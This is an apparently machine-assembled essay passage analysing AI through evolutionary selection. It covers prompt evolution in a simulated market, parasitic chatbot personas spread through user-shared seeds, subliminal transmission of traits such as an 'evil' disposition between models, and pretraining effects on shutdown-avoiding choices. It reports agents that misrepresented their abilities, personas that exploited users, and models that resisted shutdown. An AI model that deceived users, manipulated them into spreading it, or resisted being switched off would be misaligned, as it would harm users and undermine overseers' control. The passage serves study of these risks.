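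Accuracy in the neutral condition rose from 38 to 67 percent. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), but Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out some mutation bias. They therefore compared the conditions' final rounds instead. The accuracy condition ended with more correct answers than the neutral one (p = 0.041), and the token condition ended with fewer correct answers and fewer tokens. Token use in the accuracy condition was not significantly higher than in the neutral condition (p = 0.212). They attribute three of the four changes to selection and leave the rise in token use unexplained.

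Selection's share of the rise in accuracy is less certain. Accuracy rose 57 points with selection and 29 without it, so biased rewriting could account for up to about half of the rise if it worked equally strongly in both conditions. Its effect was probably weaker in the accuracy condition, where fewer agents went bankrupt and Claude therefore rewrote fewer prompts. The token condition provides stronger evidence for selection, because any bias in rewriting was toward longer and more accurate answers, and selection pushed the population the other way.

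The lineages support this reading. Some founding lineages disappear by chance in any small population, which is why fewer than seven of the original twenty were left in the neutral condition. The token condition had almost the same turnover but kept only 1.3 lineages on average. In eight of its ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. The accuracy condition ended with 5.1 lineages, not far below the neutral figure, but it replaced fewer than half as many agents, so random removal should have left more lineages than in the neutral condition.

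Complex adaptations had little time to evolve in the experiment. The ten accuracy runs involved 386 agents in total, 200 of them founders, so an average run added only about nineteen new prompts. A single rewrite telling an agent to show its working may supply much of the benefit. The careful mathematicians and silent calculators are therefore probably adaptations only in the weaker sense.

### The prompt as replicator and the agent as interactor

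In this market, the agent was the interactor and its prompt was the replicator. The program paid, charged or removed each agent as a whole, based on answers that depended on the weights, the prompt and chance. New agents inherited only the prompt. Claude rewrote the prompt each time, but the new prompts resembled their ancestors closely enough for the population to respond to selection.

Every answer depended on the weights, but they could not explain why one agent outlasted another, since all the agents had the same ones. If we count weight files, the population did not evolve, because it consisted of twenty agents with the same weights in both round 1 and round 25. Testing only the model would have shown no difference between a service that was right 94 percent of the time and one that was right 10 percent of the time.

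Pilgrim and colleagues compare the token-saving agents to the selfish AIs that Hendrycks describes, because the agents kept their costs low and gave useless answers. No agent was pursuing its own interest, and none could have planned to exploit a payment rule it did not know. Pilgrim and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. Those agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Prompts changed under competition in both experiments, but each of Ying's agents revised its own. That process did not require differences in survival, so it is closer to learning than to natural selection.

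Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated market was very simple. They used one model and one kind of task, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot. The agents did not communicate, trade or set prices. Pilgrim and colleagues describe the design as close to an evolutionary algorithm, a program that keeps and varies whatever scores best, with money as the score. They also never charged for errors and tokens together. Most real customers care about both, and a customer who checks the answers will not keep paying for wrong ones. The collapse in accuracy is therefore most relevant to work that buyers cannot or do not check. Pilgrim and colleagues note that such work exists and that most AI systems already have some limit or price on tokens.

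### Personas that spread among users

A program did all the copying in the experiment, but on the internet people do it for their own reasons, and they often copy personas. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest that models learn to simulate many characters from their training text and that later training refines one of these into the usual assistant. A user's prompt or a long conversation can bring out a different character.

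Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, for people who believed they had awakened a persona in a chatbot. The personas were strikingly alike. Many produced mystical writing about spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness, so Lopez called them spiral personas. Nearly all the cases began with ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o, but most other large models could sustain a persona once a user introduced it. The pattern was almost absent before January 2025 and became common at the start of April. Lopez suspects that OpenAI's March 27 update to ChatGPT caused the increase. The memory feature seems to have arrived too late to start the boom, although some users thought it contributed.

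These users often set up websites and discussion groups, where they shared two kinds of text. A seed is a short prompt meant to bring out a spiral persona in a new conversation. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT after GPT-5's release, and about half worked. A spore is a longer record that defines a particular persona, so that its user can bring it back later or move it to another model. Most people made spores for their own use, but some published them. Some personas also produced long manifestos, partly so that later models would learn from them in training.

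Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms the user, usually by reinforcing false beliefs, and also gets the user to spread more such personas. Most of the cases met this definition, though many were fairly benign, and Lopez mentions that one persona may have prevented a suicide. One reader replied that the comparison to parasites left out what the users believed. People who think a chatbot is a conscious being in distress may post its messages out of misguided kindness, much as religious believers share scripture because they think it is true. Lopez answered that good motives do not settle whether a persona is parasitic, because an ant with a parasitic fungus might also feel happy about spreading it.

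Both points can be correct, because whether the relationship harms the user is a separate question from why the user copies the text. But to predict which texts will spread, we need to know why people copy them. A seed that appeals to pity will spread well among people who think chatbots suffer and poorly among people who think of them as calculators.

### What replicates when a persona spreads

Lopez regards the persona as the active entity and the language model as the material in which it exists. Raymond Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, argues that the persona is only a symptom of the replicator, which is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people. Douglas likens this pattern to a virus rather than a bacterium because it cannot act without a host. He concludes that a persona's apparent kindness is poor evidence about the effects of the pattern behind it.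 A persona might sincerely ask for friendship and still belong to a pattern that spreads by taking over users' lives.

This separates the replicator from its effects, much as the market experiment does. It is hard to tell when two conversations contain the same pattern, because two seeds with no sentence in common might produce similar personas, and one seed might produce different personas in different models. A seed or spore is easier to track because it is a definite text that people copy and edit. On this narrower account, the text is the replicator and the interactor is the instance in which the persona appears, since that is what a user finds fascinating or dull.

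Douglas draws predictions from parasitology. Parasites that need a long association with their host tend to do less harm, because a ruined host cannot pass them on. A persona that depends on a private relationship over several months should therefore leave its user able to function. One that depends on public posts can do more damage and still spread, provided that the user posts enough first. If a pattern spreads only between AI systems, selection would not limit the harm it does to people. Douglas expected distinct strains to develop for these routes within about a year. If spiral personas still looked much the same in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection.

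Lopez's account already gives some reason for doubt. The same users often made seeds, wrote manifestos and built websites, and Douglas says that frequent mixing of routes would count against the parasite model. Douglas also lists ways in which the comparison could fail:

- People can combine parts of several seeds, so there may be no stable strains.
- A model can revise a seed deliberately, which no biological parasite can do.
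- Companies change or retire the models on which the personas run, often within months.

With few users and generations that last days or weeks, there may also have been too little time for strains to separate.

### Spread without proof of selection

Lopez's evidence shows that people shared these texts and that some of them worked on others' chatbots. Selection would also require that people copy some versions of a seed more often than others because of what they contain, and that new versions inherit those differences. Pilgrim and colleagues could test this because they knew the parent of every prompt. Neither Lopez nor Douglas reports which seeds descended from which or how often people copied each one.

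The personas may be alike for reasons other than descent. Lopez thinks that the main themes arose independently in most cases, and reports that some users were upset to find other people posting insights they had thought were their own. GPT-4o may have tended to produce this kind of persona in long conversations of a certain sort, in which case the personas would be similar because they came from the same model. Lopez wanted to find out whether the personas' frequent use of the word "ache", apparently about the lack of continuity between chats, spread by copying or arose separately each time.

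A calculation from the study of epidemics helps to separate copying from independent origin. Let N be the number of new personas in a given week, m the number that a model produces each week without any seed, and r the average number of further personas that each one leads to in the following week. Then

N_next = m + rN

If r is below 1, the number of new personas per week settles at m/(1 − r), which is 200 when m = 100 and r = 0.5. If the company then withdraws the model, so that m falls to 0, the number drops to 100, then 50, then 25. If r is above 1, the personas keep spreading even after the company withdraws the model.

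Lopez saw the phenomenon decline noticeably in August 2025, after OpenAI removed GPT-4o. One reader of Douglas's essay argued that large numbers of new cases stopped appearing once that model was gone, and took this as evidence of habits in its weights rather than a personality that can move between models. The decline suggests that r was below 1, but the evidence is weak because nobody counted cases systematically and some new ones were still appearing when Lopez published the account on September 11. With r below 1, some seeds could still have done better than others, but their lines of descent would usually have been short, giving selection little chance to improve them.

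### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

The history of GPT-4o is better evidence that a persona can affect the survival of the model that produces it. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as complacent and people-pleasing, and says some users had become attached to it. They protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. Lopez says the model came back after a few days, so OpenAI may have announced the reversal before it restored access.

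On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o again, and it did so on February 13. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using the model in custom GPTs until April 3, and OpenAI said outside developers would still have access through its API.

The protest therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. OpenAI says some paying users had asked for more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Only that preference concerns the persona. OpenAI made the decision and does not say how much the preference influenced it, but it probably had some influence, so the model's manner toward its users seems to have affected its survival.

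People's attachment to a friendly product is enough to explain the campaign, even if GPT-4o had no plan. Lopez wonders whether the campaign was more than luck and warns that future models will know that such campaigns can work. One rescued model does not establish that selection favors endearing personas in general. Establishing that would require comparing many models and finding that the warmer ones stay in service longer than equally capable rivals.

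By January 2026, according to OpenAI, only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That would still be 190,000 people if ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, as Lopez estimates, and free users had lost the choice in August. OpenAI also says that the complaints directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, and it cited these improvements as a reason it could retire GPT-4o. Users who asked for the old style had therefore helped to produce the models that replaced the old weights. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, less than a month after GPT-4o.

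Some users did not accept the replacements. A few days before the February retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on their efforts in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI had not released GPT-4o's weights, so users could not copy them. They could save instructions and old conversations, as people do when they make a spore, and use them to get another model to respond in a similar manner. A persona could survive this way after its original weights went out of use, but only as far as the new model could imitate it.

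## Traits and ideas passed on through training data

A saved conversation can revive a persona only while it is in a model's context. If the conversation ends up in a training set, it can change the weights of a later model, which may then behave like that persona without having the conversation in its context. Traits can pass this way between models that share no weights and belong to rival companies. Traits do not always pass on, and it is often hard to tell whether one has.

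### From one model's answers to another model's habits

Suppose a chatbot opens one answer in ten with a compliment to the user. Its answers vary from one conversation to the next, and users post some of them online. A laboratory later gathers text from the web, discards whatever its filters rate as spam or repetition, and trains a new model on the rest. Selection enters if answers with compliments are more or less likely than others to get through one of these stages. Let x be the share of answers that contain a compliment, and let a and b be the chances that answers with and without one get through. The new share is

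x′ = ax / (ax + b(1 − x))

If users post complimentary answers twice as often as plain ones, the share of complimentary answers rises from 10 to about 18 percent. If the laboratory's filter then keeps complimentary answers half as often as plain ones, the share falls back to 10 percent.

Selection among pieces of text passes on a habit only if the new model picks it up from the text that survived. The laboratory mixes that text with material from many other sources and usually trains the model further on examples of good conduct. This further training may remove the habit or produce it independently. For example, a new model may flatter users because human raters rewarded flattery, even if its predecessor did not flatter them. To test for heredity, researchers have to train two copies of one model in the same way, one on text from a predecessor with the habit and the other on text from a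 predecessor without it. Only a difference in the habit between the two copies is evidence of heredity.

### Distillation between laboratories

In distillation, developers collect a model's answers on purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and says leading laboratories routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

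In the same statement, Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It alleges that they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and it attributes 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation the next day. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its statement describes the evidence, such as internet addresses and account records, without publishing it.

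If the account is accurate, the distillers were selecting both which traits to copy and which model to copy them from. Their prompts concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also expects the resulting models to lack Claude's safeguards. The distillers would have had little reason to collect refusals, so distillation may separate traits that copying a weight file would keep together.

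How much a student model gains from a teacher's output may depend on how closely the two models are related. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), a Llama model trained on text from a Qwen model did no better than one trained on its own output, and did worse on two benchmarks. But the Qwen teacher had only half a billion weights and the Llama student had a billion, so the result offers little evidence about what a weak model can learn from a much stronger one.

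### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also transmit traits that nobody chose. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, in work later published in *Nature* (2026), and called it subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the basic experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and the experimenters discard any reply that contains anything else. They train a student from the same base model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often names the owl.

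The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues used 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 3 percent of the time when they adjusted all its weights, and 87 percent of the time when they trained only a very small adapter. With 500,000 lists, students acquired a strong preference with either method, but repeating a small set many times was much less effective than adding new lists. They suggest that small adapters and large datasets both favor simple solutions, and that a general liking for cats may be a simpler change than memorizing thousands of lists.

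There is good evidence that the effect does not require adapters, the most common kind of which is LoRA. Full training succeeded with 500,000 lists, and when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate, or step size, separately for each adapter size, the smallest adapters worked best. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was a by-product of adapters. In their tests, medium-sized adapters transmitted preferences best and full training did not transmit them at all, but they used 10,000 examples and the same learning rate for adapters of every size.

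Nief and colleagues trained a student model on lists from a wolf-loving teacher model, using the standard system prompt for Qwen models. With a medium-sized adapter, the student mentioned wolves in about 50 percent of its answers under that prompt but in only 13 percent when the prompt was empty, compared with 9 percent for the untrained model. A model can therefore inherit a trait that rarely shows, much as an animal can carry a gene that has an effect only in certain conditions.

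### Why related models inherit more

According to Feng and colleagues, Cloud's group found that transmission through numbers largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Feng's group tested this by training two students on the same million number lists, written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the adapter settings. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Feng's group ran each setting once.

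A rough calculation suggests why kinship matters. Let the base model's weights be θ₀ and the teacher's be θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that produces the trait. (A prompt does not change the weights, but its effect may be similar to that of such a change.) The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ, where J records how each output responds to each weight. If a student starts at θ₀ and takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by δ, where

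δ ≈ ηJᵀJΔ, so Δ · δ ≈ η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

A small enough step therefore moves the student partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst perpendicular to it, whatever the inputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the same outputs could push it in any direction.

Cloud's group showed this with a small network that recognized handwritten digits, and Feng and colleagues repeated the test. The student had the same starting weights as the teacher and was trained only to match three spare outputs of the teacher on images of random noise. It learned to classify digits even though its training images contained none.

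We can express the language-model results as heritability, the slope of the student's trait against the teacher's. If a cat-loving teacher names the cat almost every time and an ordinary teacher almost never does, the slope is roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the Qwen student and a few hundredths for the Llama student, even though both received identical text. How faithfully a dataset transmits a trait therefore depends on the student as well as the data.

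Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) included the control that a test of heredity requires in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. For each student of a teacher with some trait, they trained a second student on text from the same teacher model without the trait, then subtracted the second student's score from the first's. With few examples, inheritance was imprecise. The student of a tiger-loving teacher might favor lions, and students of teachers that loved various plants often favored ferns or roses. The intended animal stood out above all the alternatives in 2 of 16 cases with 1,000 examples, and in 14 with 40,000. Inheritance through training data can therefore become more exact as the data accumulate, whereas a copied weight file is exact from the start.

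Students also inherited more worrying traits. Dong and colleagues prompted one teacher to be evil and had it write only numbers. Other language models classified 33.7 percent of answers as unsafe for a student trained on 40,000 of the evil teacher's examples, compared with 2.0 percent for the control student. Human judges gave similar figures. Feng and colleagues also repeated a test in which the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students with small adapters inherited this habit from number lists, but fully trained students did not.

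The effect does not appear in every model or for every message. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found that prompting a teacher produced meaningful transmission in only one of four models and failed to transmit a more complex message, "AI is superior to humans". *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the experiment to models that also process images. The student chose one animal 40.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.5 percent for the control student.

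### Traits that cross between families

Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. In the phantom transfer experiment, a teacher model with a preference for something such as Catholicism answers everyday questions, and filters remove any answer that refers to it. Student models from other families can still acquire the preference from the remaining answers. Feng and colleagues found that about one in two hundred rows of the filtered data contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". When they generated new data and filtered it with a stricter judge, students trained with the smallest adapter mentioned Catholicism about half as often. At least part of the preference was therefore conveyed by the meaning of the text, which unrelated models can also learn.

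Dong and colleagues found some transmission between families as well. They told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT, removed every mention of the name from its output, and trained a student from Google's Gemma family on 100,000 examples. The student then ranked GPT as its most likely identity. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misaligned behavior passed most readily when the training text came from the teacher's own family, but much of it still passed when other models wrote the text. The experimenters had trained those models to misbehave too, so the test does not show how much such behavior passes through text from an ordinary model.

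### Text about how AI behaves

Models also learn from what people write about AI, including news, safety research and science fiction. If much of this text describes machines that deceive their makers, a model trained on it might predict that an AI will behave that way, and so behave that way itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights that differed only in the AI-related text they were trained on. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more trained on ordinary text plus a set of synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the data. In these documents, AI systems faced high-stakes choices and chose badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

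They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action usually gave the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like some of these scenarios but not others.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
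| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and only the good examples affected answers about situations the documents did not cover. The benefit of removing text is harder to interpret. The filter targeted text about AI in general and flagged about 9 percent of the main training data, so the model may have made fewer misaligned choices partly because it knew less about AI.

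Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same further training in helpful and safe conversation. With a system prompt instructing it to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples had done worse than the one trained on ordinary text before this further training, but now did better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to correct in later training.

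These models are small by current standards, the test consisted of simple choices, and Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per condition. Even so, the large effect of the good examples is convincing evidence that text about AI can change a model's choices. It is weaker evidence of heredity between models, because if every laboratory trains on the same stories, all their models may shift together. Lines of models could diverge if each company wrote stories only for its own models.

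People may retell a story about a murderous computer because it is frightening, regardless of its effect on future models. That effect would still spread with the story, much as errors spread with brevity in the simulated market of prompts.

### Model collapse as a loss of variation

Training on model output can also reduce variation. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degraded when each generation trained on text from the one before. In this process, called model collapse, rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one sentence in 1,000, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If none does, a successor trained only on those sentences has no example of the phrase, and later generations are unlikely to recover it.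 Small animal populations lose rare genes in the same way, through genetic drift.

Developers do not have to discard their old data, however. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse does not occur if each generation trains on the original human data together with everything that earlier models produced. A simple case shows the difference. Suppose each generation has to estimate one number, such as the average length of a sentence, from batches of n sentences whose lengths have variance σ². If generation k sees only its predecessor's output, the errors add up, and the variance of its estimate is

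kσ²/n

If it sees all the earlier batches as well, the newest batch is only one part in k of the data, and the variance is

(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²) < (π²/6)σ²/n

The first expression grows without limit, while the second never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this kind of result to a broad class of statistical models.

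*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) compares models with ones trained on the same amount of purely real data. By that standard, it finds that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. This is consistent with the bounded error in the example above, because k batches of real sentences would give a variance of only σ²/(kn), which makes accumulated synthetic text much worse than new human text. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) attributes much of the debate to such differences in what researchers mean by collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists remedies that include accumulating real data and keeping its share of the training set high.

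A trait that has disappeared from current models can return if a laboratory trains on archived text from before the trait was lost. The archive is a little like soil that holds dormant seeds.

### Are ideas the replicators?

If text can preserve a trait while models are replaced, perhaps ideas are the units of selection that matter. Dawkins suggested in 1976 that tunes, slogans and beliefs spread from mind to mind much as genes spread from body to body, and he called them memes. One such idea is that a computer might kill to avoid being switched off. HAL 9000, the computer that does this in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has been famous since 1968, long before modern chatbots. Tice and colleagues designed their filter to catch mentions of such characters. The idea has outlasted many models, and it can reach new ones at every laboratory that trains on the web.

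It is much harder to say what counts as a copy of this idea. A film script has exact copies, but a model trained on thousands of retellings and reviews blends them with everything else in its data. A model might also arrive at the idea without the film, since a machine that is switched off cannot finish its task. The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a similar objection to memes in general, arguing that people may hold similar ideas without copying them because their minds work alike. Dong and colleagues showed how this can happen in models. Their teacher models loved different plants, but the student models all liked ferns because they shared a base model, not because of their teachers' preferences.

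Theorists of cultural evolution reply, with good reason, that selection does not need exact copies. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd argued in 2002 that culture can evolve without replicators, and Godfrey-Smith argues the same about evolution in general. If learners are strongly drawn to a few forms of an idea, those forms behave like distinct variants, and one can become more common than another. Ferns and roses could compete this way even if no student copied its teacher exactly.

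Blending does not prevent selection either. Suppose each new model's tendency to flatter is the average of n sources, plus some random change of its own. If the sources that pass the filters are more flattering than the rest, the new models' average rises by the full difference, however large n is. Blending does reduce the differences among the new models. If the variance among the sources is V and new changes add M, the variance in the next generation is

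V_next = V/n + M

The variance settles at 2M with two sources per model, and barely above M with a thousand. Models that learn from thousands of shared sources would therefore differ mainly in what their developers had recently added. Selection could still move the whole industry in one direction, but lines of descent would be hard to tell apart.

Ideas can therefore evolve by selection without being replicators. An idea is more like a trait such as height, which parents pass on even though no single thing is copied. Particular texts, like the seeds that spread personas, are better candidates for replicators.

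To show that an idea has passed from one model to another, researchers need features that are unlikely to arise independently. Scholars of medieval manuscripts work out which scribe copied from which by looking for shared mistakes. A Gemma model that identifies itself as GPT has made this kind of mistake, and the controls in Dong and colleagues' experiment make its source fairly clear. A model's reluctance to be switched off is much weaker evidence of descent, because it could come from an earlier model, a film, or the model's own reasoning about its task.

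## Companies and their methods of development

In Dalla Riva's bracket experiments, a training recipe passed from one generation of models to the next, but the weights did not. Outside the laboratory, such recipes mostly belong to companies, which also have their own methods of testing models, deciding when to release them and hiring the people who build them. If companies that use some methods grow while others shrink, the methods behind most of the world's models will change, even if no model leaves a descendant. Economists have thought about firms in this way since at least 1950.

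### Selection by profit

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that economists don't need to assume, as textbooks used to, that firms do whatever will maximize their profit. Alchian objected that this assumption is no guide to action when the future is uncertain, because different choices have overlapping ranges of possible outcomes and nobody can tell which choice will earn the most. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals to survive.

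Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random. Only one road has gas stations, so soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. AI developers could also succeed by chance. Suppose ten of them choose training methods according to their founders' tastes, and one method happens to produce models that are good at programming. If programmers turn out to be the best-paying customers, that developer will prosper, and its founder may come to believe the success was planned.

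Alchian's predictions concern the whole set of firms rather than any one of them. If wages rise, every employer might truthfully say in a survey that he has not changed his workforce. The average firm will still use less labor over time, because higher wages raise costs most for firms that use a lot of labor, making them more likely to fail.

Alchian treats imitation, innovation and profit as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. Some copy badly and accidentally make an improvement, which others then copy.

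### Routines and firms

For selection to act on firms, something about a firm has to stay the same long enough to affect whether the firm survives. Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) proposed that a firm's routines do this, and compared them to genes. The comparison is loose, because the firms in their models do not reproduce in any ordinary sense and they change their routines on purpose rather than by accident.

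In *The Firm as an Interactor*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) tried to define a routine more exactly, as an organized group's disposition to act in a certain way when certain cues occur. A routine is a capacity rather than the behavior itself, so a firm that closes for the weekend still has its routines. It depends on the habits of several people, with each person's action prompting the next. An AI developer's release process is a routine in this sense. When a model finishes training, one group tests it, another studies the results, and someone with authority decides whether to release it.

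Hodgson and Knudsen count routines as replicators because one organization's routine can help cause a similar routine in another. The new routine gets the relevant information from the original, which continues to exist.

The firm is the interactor in their scheme. Customers and suppliers make contracts with the firm, not with one of its teams, and its success or failure affects how common its routines become. To say when something is cohesive enough to be an interactor, they let p(i, j) be the probability that i perishes if j does, and ε be a small number. For a firm w, a routine r inside it, and any other replicator or interactor x outside it, they require

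p(r, w) ≥ 1 − ε, p(x, w) < ε and p(w, x) < ε

A firm's routines nearly always die with it, but outsiders do not, and the firm can survive the loss of any one outsider. The routines must also be part of the firm's structure, and the firm's properties must affect how many successors the routines have.

Some methods of AI development fit these conditions better than others. A release process that depends on how thirty particular people work together would probably disappear if the company went bankrupt. A published training recipe would survive the bankruptcy, so by this definition it is not one of the company's own replicators. Hodgson and Knudsen exclude employees' personal habits for the same reason. A developer that rents all its computers from one provider might not qualify as an interactor if it could not outlive the provider.

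The requirement that routines disappear with the firm seems too strict for AI. A published recipe can still become more common because a company that uses it does well and others notice.

### From a method to more of the same method

Selection can favor a method only if its results affect how widely people use it later. In AI, this usually happens through money. If a developer uses a method to train a good model, customers pay for the model and investors put money into the company. The company spends much of this money on computing power, which it uses to train larger models by the same method or to extend the method to new tasks. Rivals also copy as much of the method as they can learn.

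Each step from a good method to its greater use is unreliable. The quality of a model depends on its data and computing power as well as on the method. Customers may choose a mediocre model because it comes with their office software. Investors pay for expected returns, so a method can attract money before it has earned any. The company may also spend its new computing power on a different method.

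We can get a rough idea of how much this matters by treating the process as a chain of four correlations: between the quality of the method and that of the model, between the model and the money, between the money and the computing power, and between the computing power and the later use of the method. If each correlation is 0.7, and each stage depends only on the one before it, the correlation between a method's quality and its later use is

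0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

Better methods would still tend to spread, but there would be many exceptions.

### What one developer can inherit from another

In *From Firms to Computation*, a theoretical paper on firms that use AI, Harré (2025) notes that institutional knowledge passes between organizations as well as from one generation to the next. How well it passes depends on the kind of knowledge.

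A training recipe exists largely as code and settings, which its owner can reuse exactly. A rival may have only a published paper that leaves out the settings, plus whatever it can work out from the finished model. Evaluation practices are also hard for a rival to copy in full. Anyone can run a public test, but learning a team's sense of which results are alarming and which come from a fault in the test is much harder.

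A developer can copy a rival's safety policy almost word for word, but the routine of following the policy is harder to copy because it requires people who check for violations and managers who listen to them. Hodgson and Knudsen add that a government or an association of employers can impose a routine on many organizations at once. If a law required every developer to run the same test, the test would become universal without having helped any company succeed.

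People also take knowledge with them when they change employers, which Hodgson and Knudsen regard as one of the main ways routines spread. An engineer who leaves alone takes skills and habits, but a routine needs several people who are used to working together, so a group that leaves together can take more. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, which is about as close as AI companies come to reproducing.

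Hodgson and Knudsen think organizations are worse than individuals at imitation. People have evolved to notice which parts of someone's behavior matter, whereas complex organizations are recent and may have little of this ability. Successful copying usually combines written instructions with a lot of personal contact. Buying the other company is not a dependable substitute for copying it. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that a firm can survive inside its buyer, but they conclude from research on mergers that teams and routines seldom come through one intact.

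### Anthropic's pause commitment

A company can also change its methods and stay in business. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for developing more capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. A new version took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

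The company's managers rewrote the rule, and the same company existed before and after the change. No company with the pledge failed or lost ground to one without it, so this was not natural selection removing a disadvantageous trait.

The Price equation separates these two kinds of change. Let z be 1 for a company that has a pause pledge and 0 for one that does not, let w be the factor by which the company grows, and let Δz be any change in its own policy. If the companies start at equal size, the average of z, weighted by size, changes by

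Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

where E stands for the average over companies. Suppose there are two companies, one with the pledge and one without, so that z̄ is 0.5. If the company with the pledge stays the same size while its rival triples, z̄ falls to 0.25. The whole fall comes from the first term, which measures selection among companies. If instead both companies double in size and the first one drops its pledge, z̄ falls to 0. The first term is then zero, because the companies grew equally, and the whole fall comes from the second term. Anthropic's revision belongs in the second term.

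Hodgson and Knudsen would still call some decisions of this sort selection. They distinguish selection by the outside market from managers' choices among routines inside a firm, which they call "vicarious selection", following the psychologist Donald Campbell. Managers discard a routine that they expect to do badly, so it is never tested in the market. This fits the revision well, since the new rule refers to competitors. Anthropic's managers seem to have expected that the company would lose its place in the industry if it paused.

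They may have been right, but their expectation is only indirect evidence of what would have happened, because managers can misjudge a market and can have several reasons for a decision. To show that selection works against pause pledges, we would need to compare a number of companies and find that pledges slowed the growth of those that made them. Alchian's employers are the reverse case, because the average firm changed even though no employer changed anything.

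The difference affects which remedies would work. If companies drop their pledges because they fear being overtaken, an agreement binding all of them to pause together would remove much of the reason, and a company could quickly restore its old rule. If companies with pledges were shrinking, persuading one to keep its pledge would do little for the industry as a whole, because that company would do less and less of its work.

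### A handful of companies

A few large companies develop most of the leading models. These companies grow, merge and occasionally split, but they seldom produce new companies. Godfrey-Smith defines a Darwinian population partly by differences in how much its members reproduce, so AI developers barely qualify as one. With so few developers, chance may also matter more than any advantage of one method over another.

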